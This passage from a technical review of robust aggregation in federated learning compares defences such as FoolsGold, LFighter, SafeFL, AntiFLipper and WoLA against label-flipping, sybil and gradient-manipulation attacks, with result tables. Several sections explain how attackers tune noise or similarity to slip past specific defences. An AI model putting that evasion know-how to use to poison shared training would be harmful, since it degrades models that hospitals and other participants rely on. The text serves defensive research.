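FABA's term grows without bound as the malicious fraction approaches one third, and the trimmed mean's does the same as it approaches one half. Restoring the constants would favour the mean even more. At a malicious fraction of 20%, FABA's term would rise from 0.25 to 1 and centred clipping's from 0.20 to 4.8, when scaled so that the mean's term stays at 0.04. However, all the terms except those in the last row are upper bounds, and a rule can do much better in practice than its bound.

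The last row comes from a second impossibility proof, which works like the case of the ten clients. Peng and colleagues construct two situations in which the server receives the same set of contributions but different clients are honest. Any method that doesn't know who is malicious must produce the same model in both, so in at least one of them its error is at least of order $\delta^2\min\{A^2, \xi^2\}$. If $A$ is no larger than $\xi$, the mean achieves this order of error, and no other rule can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Peng and colleagues call the mean order-optimal in this sense.

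The comparison favors robust rules when data is spread evenly across clients. Honest clients then nearly agree, so $\xi$ is small but $A$ is not. A robust rule therefore has an error close to zero, while the mean still has an error of $\delta^2A^2$.

The theorem concerns the loss over all the honest clients' data, to which a single class may contribute little. It is therefore compatible with Fung and colleagues' experiment, in which two sybils made a classifier label 1s as 7s while its accuracy on the other digits barely changed. With the mean, the model still misclassifies a class once the attackers outweigh the honest clients who have examples of it, even when no other rule would have a much lower overall error.

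Bounded harm can also be large. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, study an attacker who chooses in each round which labels to flip. Altering 5% of the labels was enough to cut accuracy or destabilise training under the mean, and flips chosen this way did far more damage than the same number of random ones. Spreading a fixed number of flips over more of the data could do more damage than concentrating them. They designed the attack for the mean, but it also worked against the median and the trimmed mean, where it was nearly as effective as a well-known attack that manipulates gradients directly. Their attacker knows the model and everyone's gradients in every round, which is a strong assumption for an attacker who can only edit labels.

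### Tests with one poisoned client in ten

Peng and colleagues tested the theory with ten clients, one of which had false labels. This client relabelled each digit $b$ as $9-b$ in one version of the attack, and gave each image the current model's least likely label in the other. The researchers trained softmax regression and a small neural network on MNIST, and an image network on CIFAR-10.

On evenly spread data, the mean was clearly the worst rule in softmax regression but did about as well as the robust rules with the neural networks. On fully skewed data, with each class on a single client, every rule fell short of the accuracy reached without an attack, but the mean came closest in all three models. The poisoned client had the only images of its class, so no rule could have learned that class properly. A robust rule could also exclude an honest client and lose a second class.

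The advantage is uneven in the more detailed results for the small network on MNIST. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, first with all labels correct and then with all of the poisoned client's labels flipped. Smaller values of the parameter $\beta$ mean more skewed data.

| Skew | Labels of the tenth client | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | Trimmed mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
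| $\beta = 5$ (mild) | correct | 94.4 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 94.3 |
| | flipped | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 93.7 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | correct | 94.1 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.3 |
| | flipped | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 80.5 |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | correct | 94.7 | 93.2 | 89.8 | 87.6 |
| | flipped | 85.7 | 89.5 | 93.8 | 81.1 |
| $\beta = 0.01$ (extreme) | correct | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
| | flipped | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 72.6 |

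The rows with correct labels show that robust aggregation can hurt performance on skewed data even without an attack. At the extreme setting, the trimmed mean loses over 14 points, while the mean loses none. This is the bias that Bao and He describe.

With flipped labels, the mean does best only at the extreme setting. At $\beta = 0.1$, FABA beats it by 11 points. At $\beta = 0.05$, FABA does better with an attacker than without one. FABA always removes one client out of ten, and the client with fully flipped labels is probably enough of an outlier to be the one removed, whereas without an attacker FABA has to remove an honest client. LFighter, a defence designed for label flipping, also beats the mean by 11 points at $\beta = 0.03$ when the attacker flips all its labels, but the mean does better there if the attacker flips 80% or fewer.

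So the mean's advantage depends on data so skewed that honest clients look as unusual as the attacker. Peng and colleagues recommend the mean in that case, or when the disturbance from false labels is comparable to the differences between honest clients. An operator would have to know both quantities, and measuring the differences between honest clients requires knowing which clients are honest.

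Tests with one poisoned client in ten also provide little evidence about a shared attack pattern, which needs at least two. An appendix repeats the neural network experiments with two and three poisoned clients. All rules got worse as the number rose, and the mean was still generally the best on fully skewed data. The attackers there relabelled their data by the same scheme but held different classes, so they did not all push the model towards the same wrong answer. None of these tests had several clients flipping the same source class to the same target.

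A follow-up paper, *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), studies networks with no server, where clients exchange models with their neighbours. If a client has few neighbours, a third of them may be malicious even when only a tenth of the whole network is. A robust rule has to work at that local fraction, whereas averaging gradually mixes everyone's models, so its error depends on the overall fraction and not on the shape of the network. In an experiment with ten clients, each holding one digit and one of them flipping labels, averaging stayed accurate on both networks tested, while five robust rules were much less accurate on one of them.

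### Attackers who share an aim but never communicate

False labels are a mild attack. In XFED, Mouri and colleagues let each malicious client alter its update directly, using only its own data and the global models it has received. The clients all aim to ruin the model's accuracy but exchange no information. If robust rules failed only against tightly coordinated groups, this attack should have little effect.

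Mouri and colleagues tested the attack on six datasets, of which four contain images, one contains shopping records and one contains human movements recorded by sensors. A fifth of the clients were malicious, and every dataset except the movement data was spread evenly over the clients. The table gives the percentage points of accuracy lost to the stronger of the attack's two variants. Multi-Krum averages several updates with good Krum scores instead of choosing one, and FLAME is a defence against backdoors.

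| Aggregation | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | 81.4 | 55.3 | 76.5 |
| Median | 12.2 | 18.3 | 26.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 19.0 | 51.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 9.9 | 21.9 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 1.8 | 8.8 |

With mean aggregation, accuracy on MNIST fell from about 95% before the attack to under 14% after it. This doesn't contradict Peng and colleagues, because the attackers here could alter their updates directly, which leaves the harm unbounded, and the honest clients' data were evenly spread. Under these conditions the median, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum are much better than the mean, though a loss of 12 points on an easy task is still a poor result.

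Newer and more elaborate defences did not reliably outperform these early rules. On MNIST, three others (SignGuard, FreqFed and clipped clustering) each lost 80 points or more. FoolsGold, the defence of Fung and colleagues, lost 5 points on Fashion-MNIST and 54 on CIFAR-10. Against several of these defences, 5% malicious clients were enough to do serious damage.

XFED usually did more damage than attacks whose participants pool their information. The main exceptions were against Krum and the trimmed mean, where an attack tailored to those rules sometimes did slightly better. Attackers evidently don't need to communicate to be dangerous to a robust rule. Mouri and colleagues did not compare these attackers with equally strong ones pursuing unrelated aims, so the results don't show how much the common aim contributes to the damage.

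FLTrust held up best. Its server computes a reference update from its own small trusted dataset, called a root dataset, and filters out client updates that point in a different direction. It therefore depends on the root dataset rather than on what the majority of clients send, as Krum and the median do. On the shopping data, making the root dataset's mix of classes more lopsided lowered accuracy from 73.9% to 61.9%. Mouri and colleagues object that a server holding client data defeats the purpose of federated learning, though an operator could sometimes gather examples elsewhere. They recommend FLTrust where a root dataset is available, and otherwise Multi-Krum, as long as fewer than 20% of the clients are malicious.

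### How realistic large groups of attackers are

Mouri and colleagues built XFED partly because they find the usual assumptions about collusion implausible. An attacker would have to control many devices and coordinate them through a command server, which firewalls may detect and whose loss would end the attack. Phones are also hard to coordinate because they join and leave training unpredictably. Hospitals and banks take part more regularly, but the attacker would have to break into several of them, each with its own security staff. An attacker who uses fake clients doesn't have to break into anything, but a server that verifies its participants may reject them.

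Shejwalkar and colleagues used similar arguments in 2022 to conclude that the fraction of malicious clients in production systems is likely to be so small that FedAvg is robust enough. Mouri and colleagues agree that collusion is costly but reject this conclusion, because malware would make collusion unnecessary. They cite Triada and Joker, two families of Android malware, as evidence that programs can spread silently and manipulate devices, although neither attacked federated learning.

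Even if the malicious clients don't need to communicate, the attacker still has to infect them, and 5% of a million phones is 50,000. Mouri and colleagues simulated 50,000 clients, with the server picking 500 per round, and the attack worked about as well as in their other experiments. But most of their experiments use between 40 and 100 clients that all take part in every round. This setup resembles a federation of hospitals or companies, where one piece of malware is least likely to reach a fifth of the participants.

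## Treating similarity between clients as a sign of attack

Krum favours updates that lie close together, so attackers can get one selected by sending nearly identical updates. Fung and colleagues instead treat closeness as a sign of attack. They reason that sybils should send more similar updates than honest clients do, because sybils share a goal while honest clients hold different data. Their defence, FoolsGold, therefore lowers the weight of any client whose updates look too much like another client's. The server doesn't have to estimate the number of attackers or assume that most clients are honest, but it must see every client's update, which secure aggregation prevents.

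### From similarities to weights

In each round, the server goes through six steps.

1. It adds up all the updates that client $i$ has sent so far, which gives the client's history $H_i = \sum_t u_{i,t}$.
2. It computes the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ between every pair of histories. Only the output layer counts, and weights that matter more to the model's predictions count for more. Let $v_i$ be client $i$'s highest similarity to any other client.
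3. If $v_j > v_i$, it multiplies $c_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$. Fung and colleagues call this pardoning. It protects an honest client that somewhat resembles a sybil, because the sybil will usually resemble another sybil even more.
4. It gives each client the score $\alpha_i = 1 - \max_j c_{ij}$, then divides all the scores by the largest one, so that at least one client has a score of 1.
5. It replaces each score by $\kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right)$, the logit step, and rounds results below 0 up to 0 and results above 1 down to 1.
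6. It multiplies each client's current update by its score and adds the results to the model.

Comparing histories helps because single updates are noisy. Suppose every sybil's update consists of a fixed shared part and a random part three times as long. Two such updates have a cosine of only 0.1. After 100 rounds, the shared part of each history has grown 100-fold and the random part only about 10-fold, so the cosine between the histories is about 0.92. The histories of honest clients also grow more similar in this way if their updates have a shared part.

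With $\kappa = 1$, the value Fung and colleagues used, the logit step turns every score below about 0.38 into 0 and every score above about 0.62 into 1. For example, two sybils might have a cosine similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.2 to one honest client.

| | Sybil A | Sybil B | Honest client |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest similarity | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| After pardoning | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
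| One minus similarity | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Divided by the largest score | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Final weight | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Pardoning multiplies the honest client's similarity of 0.2 by 0.2/0.95. The logit step gives each sybil a weight of about −2.4, which the server raises to 0.

Now suppose that the two similar clients are honest hospitals with similar patients, and that the third client is an attacker. The arithmetic is the same, so each hospital gets a weight of 0, the attacker gets a weight of 1, and only the attacker's update changes the model.

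The hospitals can lose all their weight even if they are not much more similar to each other than to the attacker. With a cosine of 0.9 between the hospitals and 0.7 between each hospital and the attacker, both hospitals again get a weight of 0 and the attacker gets 1. If all three cosines were 0.9, every client would keep its full weight, because the server divides by the largest score. The weights therefore depend mostly on which clients are more alike than the others, and FoolsGold works if those clients are the attackers.

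### Tests with sybils

Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on handwritten digits, faces, product reviews and records of network traffic. In most experiments, each class belonged entirely to one honest client, which favours FoolsGold because it makes the honest clients' updates very different from each other. The main results come from a simpler version that compared single updates instead of histories and gave all output weights equal importance. They tested the use of histories and unequal weighting separately. History was needed, for example, when sybils trained on one example at a time and mislabelled only 80% of their data.

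In the most lopsided test, 990 sybils whose data had 1s labelled as 7s joined ten honest clients. FoolsGold stopped the attack and kept accuracy high, but without the logit step the attack succeeded. The example above suggests that this happened because each sybil still has a score of 0.05 before that step, so the 990 sybils have a total score of about 50, while the ten honest clients have at most 10.

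The researchers compared FoolsGold with Multi-Krum and gave Multi-Krum the exact number of sybils, which a real server wouldn't know. Multi-Krum failed once sybils made up more than a third of the clients, because the honest clients' updates varied more than the sybils' did and it removed honest clients. FoolsGold still worked with nine sybils against ten honest clients.

In another experiment, five sybils tried to make the model read 0s as 1s, against ten honest clients. To vary how much data the clients had in common, the researchers changed the share of each client's data drawn evenly from all classes, from none to all of it, separately for sybils and honest clients. The attack never succeeded on more than 1% of the test images, for either digits or faces. In a further test on digits that covered every pair of source and target class, the highest success rate was 2%.

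FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, who has no other attacker to resemble. On the network traffic data, it wrongly penalised an honest client for resembling the attacker, and the model became worse at recognising that client's class. When a single client tried to plant a backdoor in the digit classifier, the attack failed, but accuracy fell below 80% because the model rarely predicted 7, the backdoor's target. Fung and colleagues suggest pairing FoolsGold with a rule for small numbers of attackers. In their test, Multi-Krum, set to expect one attacker, stopped a lone attacker while FoolsGold stopped five sybils. Neither rule alone stopped both attacks.

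Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023), in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, confirmed on CIFAR-10 that FoolsGold resists sybils much better than FedAvg. They also measured how much computation it needs, which grows with the square of the number of clients because FoolsGold compares every pair. With 1,000 clients, there are about 500,000 pairs. FoolsGold gave poor protection in networks without a server, where a client may not receive the sybils' similar updates. Phones that take part only once or twice probably cause a similar problem, because they have almost no history to compare.

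### Honest clients who resemble each other

*Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* reports a less favourable result for FoolsGold, from a test with MNIST spread evenly over 100 clients and attackers relabelling 7s as 1s. As soon as there were attackers, accuracy on 7s collapsed and the attack succeeded almost every time. Every other method did better, including plain averaging. The honest clients' output-layer gradients were so similar that FoolsGold penalised them and accepted updates from some of the attackers.

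This seems to contradict the success rates below 1% that Fung and colleagues found even for evenly spread digits. The amount of local training probably explains much of the difference. In the earlier experiments, clients typically took one step on 50 random examples per round, and the randomness kept their updates dissimilar. In the later experiment, each client went through all its data three times per round, which averaged out much of that randomness.

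FoolsGold's results on other data also depended on whether attackers resembled each other more than honest clients did. It did well on CIFAR-10 photographs spread evenly across clients, which vary more than digits, and on film reviews, where honest clients differed somewhat and the attackers were nearly identical. It did worse when CIFAR-10 labels were moderately skewed across clients, because the skew made everyone's gradients more varied and the attackers' similarity harder to detect. It also did poorly when each MNIST client held a single digit but several honest clients shared each digit, because those clients looked like sybils.

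The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) says FoolsGold aggregates more fairly on uneven data because it reduces the weight of overrepresented gradients. That can help if a few near-duplicate clients would otherwise dominate, but in the single-digit experiment the overrepresented clients were the ones that had the data.

### Attackers who look less alike

An attacker who knows about FoolsGold can try to make its sybils less similar. According to Fung and colleagues, the more a sybil's update differs from the others, the harder it is to detect but the less it contributes to the attack, so the attacker needs more sybils for the same effect. Attackers can reduce this loss by confining the differences to weights that hardly affect predictions, such as those for the black borders of digit images. FoolsGold therefore gives such weights less importance, but doing so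 too aggressively makes honest clients look alike as well. Fung and colleagues acknowledge that a knowledgeable attacker with enough sybils can still succeed.

Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) tested both readings of closeness in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*. They divided 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals, which trained a model to predict which patients would die in hospital. Sybils joined in round 10 of 50. In one attack, each sybil trained on 5,000 real records with the outcomes reversed. The table gives the final model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a patient who died above one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5.

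| Rule | 5 sybils (33%) | 10 sybils (50%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |

The median, Krum and FoolsGold all worked against five sybils. With ten, the median and Krum produced models that ranked most patients the wrong way round, while FoolsGold gave the sybils less than 4% of the weight. FoolsGold also withstood 15 sybils that all sent the same random numbers.

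The result reversed when each sybil added its own noise to the shared random numbers, which lowered the cosine between sybils to about 0.5. The honest hospitals were now more alike than the sybils, because they were all learning the same task from similar records. With five sybils, the sybils' share of the weight rose from a third in round 10 to all of it by round 26, and the AUC fell to 0.464. This is the three-client example with the honest and malicious clients swapped. Krum kept an AUC of 0.897 even against ten noisy sybils, because the sybils were far from each other and from the hospitals.

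No single amount of noise defeated every rule, but an attacker who knows which rule the server uses can choose the amount that defeats it. The trade-off that Fung and colleagues describe gave little protection here because it concerns targeted attacks. These sybils were meant only to ruin the model, and noise does that as well as anything else. Tertulino and colleagues also left out the weighting by importance to predictions, though it is unclear whether this weighting would have helped against random numbers spread over the whole model.

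### Clustering the gradients of two classes

*Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* proposes LFighter, a defence that also looks for attackers who resemble each other. It compares only the output-layer gradients for the source and target classes, where a label flip shows most clearly.

The server doesn't know which classes are under attack, so it adds up the lengths of all the clients' gradients for each output and picks the two outputs with the largest totals. It then uses k-means, a standard clustering method, to divide the clients into two groups according to their gradients for those outputs. It scores each group by finding the largest angle between each client's gradients and those of any other member, averaging these angles, and multiplying the average by the group's share of all clients. The server discards the group with the lower score and averages the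 other group's updates.

Suppose 12 honest clients have an average largest angle of 60 degrees and eight attackers have one of 30 degrees. The honest group scores 0.6 × 60 = 36 and the attackers score 0.4 × 30 = 12, so LFighter removes the attackers. It treats a tight group as suspicious, but less so if the group is large. In the researchers' tests, LFighter worked with up to half the clients malicious. At half, the two groups are the same size, so only tightness separates them.

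As described, the procedure always discards one of the two groups, even if nobody is attacking. Label skew makes this worse, because the clearest division between clients may then come from their data. If the two outputs are "dog" and "cat", and five honest clients have many dogs and hardly any cats, their gradients for these outputs may form a small, tight group. The server would then discard those five clients and keep the attackers along with everyone else.

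A different procedure handles the extreme case in which every client has only one class. An attacker who relabels 7s as 1s then sends gradients similar to those of honest clients with 1s. The server groups the clients with a second clustering method, HDBSCAN, without fixing the number of groups in advance. If two groups have their strongest gradient at the same output, the server discards the smaller one. It also discards clients that fit no group. This works only if there are fewer attackers than honest clients with the target class, and the server has to know that the data are this skewed. It could ask the clients which classes they hold or infer this from their gradients.

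### How LFighter fares under label skew

Peng and colleagues write that LFighter works well only when clients have similar data. Rahman and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with eight attackers among 20 clients and found that its performance can deteriorate quickly. Their results are averages over three runs.

| Data | Attackers excluded | Honest clients excluded | Accuracy with LFighter | Accuracy with FedAvg |
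| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evenly spread | 100% | 0% | 73.2% | 42.1% |
| Moderate skew | 46% | 8% | 59.0% | 44.2% |
| Strong skew | 21% | 28% | 41.6% | 43.8% |

Under strong skew, LFighter excluded a larger share of the honest clients than of the attackers, and the model was slightly less accurate than with no defence.

The result for moderate skew is harder to explain, because the LFighter paper reported that the method stayed robust in a very similar setup, with CIFAR-10, 20 clients, the same type of network and the same degree of skew. The main difference is that the attackers in that paper relabelled only dogs as cats, whereas Rahman and colleagues' attackers swapped all ten classes in pairs. LFighter examines only two outputs, which can cover at most one of the five pairs, and under skew many attackers may have few examples of those two classes. On evenly spread data, where every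 attacker has examples of every class, looking at two outputs was enough. Chance also played a part, since accuracy varied by about 13 percentage points between runs.

### Detectors that trust the largest group

Most newer detectors go back to treating closeness as a sign of honesty. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, assume that most clients are honest and that honest models cluster together. In their method, SafeFL, the server clusters the clients' models for the first 25 or 30 rounds and averages only the largest cluster. It then constructs 100 artificial training examples that would move a model along roughly the same path as those early rounds. From then on, it measures the loss of every client's model on these examples. One variant, SafeFL-CL, clusters the losses and keeps the clients in the largest cluster.

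Dou and colleagues compared SafeFL with older detectors when 30% of the clients were malicious. FLAME clusters the clients' models, and FLDetector predicts each client's next model from earlier ones and flags clients whose models deviate from the prediction. The table gives the percentage of clients that each detector classified correctly on moderately skewed CIFAR-10. In the scaling attack, malicious clients enlarge backdoored updates.

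| Detector | No attack | Scaling attack | Distributed backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLAME | 57 | 84 | 82 |
| FLDetector | 65 | 100 | 89 |
| DeepSight | 100 | 88 | 88 |
| SafeFL-CL | 100 | 100 | 100 |

When there was no attack, FLAME excluded 43% of clients and FLDetector excluded 35%, all of them honest. FLAME also flagged many honest clients during attacks. In the scaling attack, it flagged 20% of the honest clients and missed 7% of the malicious ones. These two figures come from Dou and colleagues' error-rate columns with the headings exchanged. The headings appear to be swapped, because the columns match the overall accuracy only when they are switched back.

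FLDetector's accuracy fell to 69% when the malicious clients mixed the scaling attack with the distributed backdoor. FLAME's accuracy rose slightly to 89%, so not every detector does worse when the attack is less uniform.

SafeFL's other variant, SafeFL-ML, flags every client whose loss is above the median, or about half of the clients in every round. With 30% malicious clients, it could therefore classify at most about 80% correctly, yet Dou and colleagues report around 90% or more. SafeFL-CL doesn't have this problem, but it depends on the honest clients forming the largest cluster in the early rounds. If similar attackers formed a larger cluster, the server would build its artificial examples from their models, and the honest clients might then be the ones with unusual losses.

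### Evidence from outside the updates

Other defences use more than comparisons between updates. In AntiFLipper, the defence of Rahman and colleagues, each client reports how many of its examples in each class the current global model classifies correctly. The server calculates the accuracy to expect from the client's mix of classes. A client with flipped labels usually scores lower than expected, because the model's predictions don't match those labels. To catch clients that falsify their reports, the server also checks whether the direction of each client's output-layer update is unusually far from the median of all the updates, so closeness again counts as a sign of honesty.

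On moderately skewed CIFAR-10, AntiFLipper excluded all the attackers and no honest clients, whether or not the attackers falsified their reports. LFighter excluded 46% of the attackers. Under strong skew, AntiFLipper found 23 of 24 attackers over three runs when they reported truthfully, but only one when they reported results for their original labels. When attackers hold most of a class's examples, their reports largely determine the expected accuracy for that class. Honest updates also differ so much under strong skew that the check on direction hardly helps. Rahman and colleagues did not test attackers who collude.

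Tertulino and colleagues instead tried to keep sybils out. A licensing board or health ministry issues each real hospital a digital credential, and the server ignores updates from anyone without one. This stopped every sybil, however similar their updates were, but it can't stop a real hospital from poisoning its own data. When the two largest of the ten hospitals reversed their labels, AUC fell to 0.411 on average with FedAvg but stayed at 0.893 with median aggregation. Excluding sybils makes it easier to defend the median's assumption that most clients are honest. Phones have no comparable licensing authority, and credentials don't help if malware infects devices that already have them.

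## Reweighting labels in the clients' training loss

Label skew has weakened nearly every defence so far, because it spreads out the honest updates and makes malicious ones harder to tell apart from them. Most of those defences deal with the spread after the updates reach the server. Erbani and colleagues reduce it during training, by changing the loss that honest clients minimise. Their Worker Label Alignment loss (WoLA) makes each client train as if it held the same mix of classes as every other client.

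### How the weights work

Before training starts, the server announces a target share $q_y$ for each class $y$. Client $k$, in whose data class $y$ has the share $p_{k,y}$, multiplies the loss $\ell$ of every example of that class by $q_y/p_{k,y}$:

$$L_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{(x,y)} \frac{q_y}{p_{k,y}}\,\ell(x,y)$$

Erbani and colleagues illustrate this with three clients that each hold six pictures of dogs, flowers and frogs. The target is one third for each class.

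| Client | Dogs, flowers, frogs | Weight of each dog, flower, frog |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3, 2, 1 | 2/3, 1, 2 |
| B | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 |
| C | 1, 1, 4 | 2, 2, 1/2 |

Client C's label shares are 1/6 dog, 1/6 flower and 4/6 frog. Its one dog and one flower each get a weight of 1/3 ÷ 1/6 = 2, and each of its four frogs gets 1/3 ÷ 4/6 = 1/2. The frogs' weights add up to 2, so all three classes have the same total weight. Every class also has a total weight of 2 on the other two clients.

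A client's ordinary gradient is roughly the sum of the class gradients $\mu_y$, weighted by the client's own shares. WoLA's weights cancel those shares and put the target in their place:

$$g_k \approx \sum_{y} p_{k,y}\,\frac{q_y}{p_{k,y}}\,\mu_y = \sum_{y} q_y\,\mu_y$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the client, so honest clients send similar gradients even if their data are very different. Assuming pure label skew, Erbani and colleagues prove that the differences between these gradients approach zero as the amount of data grows without limit, whereas under the ordinary loss they remain.

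If the target equals the mix of classes in all the honest data, the average gradient also stays the same, so WoLA should lead to the same model as ordinary training. Without attackers, the two reached similar accuracy, though WoLA was slightly worse on one highly skewed dataset. The target can come from outside knowledge, such as national statistics on tumour types, or from class shares reported by clients. Clients may also agree to favour a class, such as rare hate speech in a content filter.

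### What a robust rule gains

In the earlier example with a single weight, seven honest clients sent the values 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 12, with a mean of 6. Four attackers at 15 moved the median to 10 and made Krum choose 15. Suppose WoLA pulls the honest values four times closer to their mean, so they run from 4.5 to 7.5.

The table also includes nearest-neighbour mixing, a step from *Fixing by Mixing* that the server can apply before any robust rule. It replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates nearest to it, counting the update itself. Here each value becomes the average of seven values.

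| Honest values | Attackers | Krum | Median | Median after mixing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 12 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 11.6 |
| 4.5 to 7.5 | 15 | 5.5, 6 or 6.5 (tied) | 7 | 6 |
| 4.5 to 7.5 | 8.25 | 8.25 | 7 | 7.4 |

Mixing makes the median worse when the honest values are widely spread. The attackers at 15 are closer to the honest client at 12 than most honest clients are, so mixing averages the attackers' values into that client's value. When the honest values are close together, the seven values nearest each one are the seven honest values, so mixing changes every honest value to exactly 6. The attackers can still get Krum to select their value by moving to 8.25, but they then do only a quarter of the damage.

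*Fixing by Mixing* proves that the error remaining after long training is at most $4\kappa G^2$, where $\kappa$ depends on the aggregation rule and $G^2$ bounds the average squared distance of honest gradients from their mean. No method can guarantee an error below the order of $(f/n)\,G^2$. Mixing is meant to lower $\kappa$, while WoLA lowers $G^2$.

With mixing, the new $\kappa$ is at most $\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1)$. This bound is lower than the old $\kappa$ only if fewer than one client in nine is malicious, but mixing has helped against larger shares of attackers in tests. On extremely skewed MNIST data with at least four attackers among 17 clients, the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates) scored 57.9% under the worst of five attacks. Mixing raised this to 75.3%, while bucketing, which averages random groups of updates and takes less computation,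 lowered it to 39.8%. *ProDiGy* (2025) likewise says that mixing takes more computation than bucketing but protects better.

Another way to make honest updates more alike is to give clients overlapping data. *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (2025) divides the training data into 100 single-class subsets and gives each device ten of them. Each device then sends an encoded combination of its gradients. This makes the honest messages more similar, which helps the median. But the method requires copying data between devices, and federated learning is meant for settings where that isn't allowed.

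### Tests with up to eight attackers among 17 clients

Erbani and colleagues tested WoLA on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Purchase100, a set of shopping records from customers grouped into 100 classes. Two, four, six or eight of the 17 clients were malicious. The server aggregated the clients' updates with the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median or Multi-Krum.

In each test, all the malicious clients carried out the same one of five attacks. In three of these attacks, every attacker sends the same vector:

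- In "Fall of Empires", the attackers send a rescaled copy of the estimated honest mean, which can point backwards.
- In "A Little Is Enough", they shift the honest mean by an amount based on the normal variation in each weight.
- In "Mimic", they all copy one honest client. Erbani and colleagues chose a client far from the mean but surrounded by other honest clients, which makes the copies hard to detect.

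The other two attacks start from each attacker's own data. In *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022), label-flipping attackers relabel every digit $b$ as $9-b$, while each sign-flipping attacker reverses its own gradient.

The next table gives accuracy in per cent on highly skewed data with six attackers, averaged over the four rules, the five attacks and the whole of training. A model that learns slowly therefore scores lower, even if its final accuracy is high.

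| Dataset | Rule alone | With mixing | With WoLA | With WoLA and mixing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 58.8 | 67.5 | 88.9 | 90.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 41.2 | 54.2 | 70.8 | 73.9 |
| Purchase100 | 15.9 | 28.9 | 43.6 | 52.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 24.5 | 32.5 | 38.9 | 49.0 |

Mixing was the best earlier method on all four datasets, but the comparison was limited. Bucketing has no effect with six or eight attackers among 17 clients, because the recommended group size falls to one. Erbani and colleagues also left out methods that need data on the server, such as Bao and He's BOBA rule, and methods that need heavy computation or tuning.

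Results against the most damaging attack on each rule were weaker than the averages. Under these attacks, with six attackers and highly skewed data, WoLA and mixing together scored 78.9% on MNIST and 37.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 49.6% and 15.6% for mixing alone. With eight attackers, no method exceeded 30% on either dataset.

On highly skewed MNIST data with six attackers, WoLA reduced the average squared distance between honest gradients and their mean from 8.91 to 0.69. The typical distance shrank by a factor of about 3.6, close to the factor of four in the example above. Better training may have caused some of this reduction rather than resulted from it, since gradients also shrink as a model learns.

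The clearest evidence for the mechanism comes from the Mimic attack, in which malicious clients copy an honest one. Copying does harm only if the copied client differs from the others, and under WoLA it differs very little. With eight attackers on highly skewed MNIST data, the median scored 12.6% alone and 91.4% with WoLA.

Label flipping gave more mixed results. These figures are for MNIST data with mild skew.

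| Rule | Six attackers, without WoLA | Six attackers, with WoLA | Eight attackers, without WoLA | Eight attackers, with WoLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 88.9 | 93.3 | 52.7 | 91.0 |
| Geometric median | 93.6 | 93.6 | 1.4 | 93.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 43.3 | 93.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

An accuracy of 1.7% is far below the 10% expected from guessing, so the model had evidently learned the attackers' labels. WoLA prevented this with the geometric median but not with Multi-Krum. Krum's original score compares each update with its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, or seven here. Each of the eight attackers can have the other seven as its nearest neighbours, so a tight group of attackers can score well however closely the honest clients agree. Krum's guarantee also requires more than 18 clients when eight are malicious, and there were only 17 here.

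These attackers flipped the labels of every class. Erbani and colleagues did not test attackers who flip the labels of only one class or report accuracy for each class.

### Small losses when there are few attackers

With two attackers, WoLA usually scored at most about one percentage point below the best earlier method. The gap was widest on highly skewed Purchase100 data, where mixing reached 69.6%, WoLA 63.2% and the two together 64.0%. Purchase100 is also the dataset where WoLA did slightly worse with no attackers.

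A likely reason is that Purchase100 has 100 classes and each client trained on batches of 128 records. A batch therefore averages barely one record per class, and under high skew it will miss many classes. With so few attackers, the benefit of closer agreement may not make up for noisier gradients. WoLA combined with mixing beat the best earlier method by 2.6 points on highly skewed CIFAR-10 data with two attackers, so WoLA isn't always a poor choice when there are few attackers.

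### Attackers who lie about their label shares

If the server computes the target from the clients' reports, attackers can submit false ones. Erbani and colleagues had every malicious client claim to hold only the rarest class. If ten classes are equally common and the server averages the reports, six such attackers among 17 clients raise one class's target from 10% to about 42%. To limit this, they had the server take the geometric median of the reports. They avoided rules that discard outliers because an honest client may have an unusual mix of classes.

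The table shows the accuracy of WoLA with mixing on highly skewed data, first with the correct target and then with the false reports.

| Dataset | Six attackers, correct | Six attackers, false | Eight attackers, correct | Eight attackers, false | Best earlier method, eight attackers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 90.0 | 89.8 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 38.0 |
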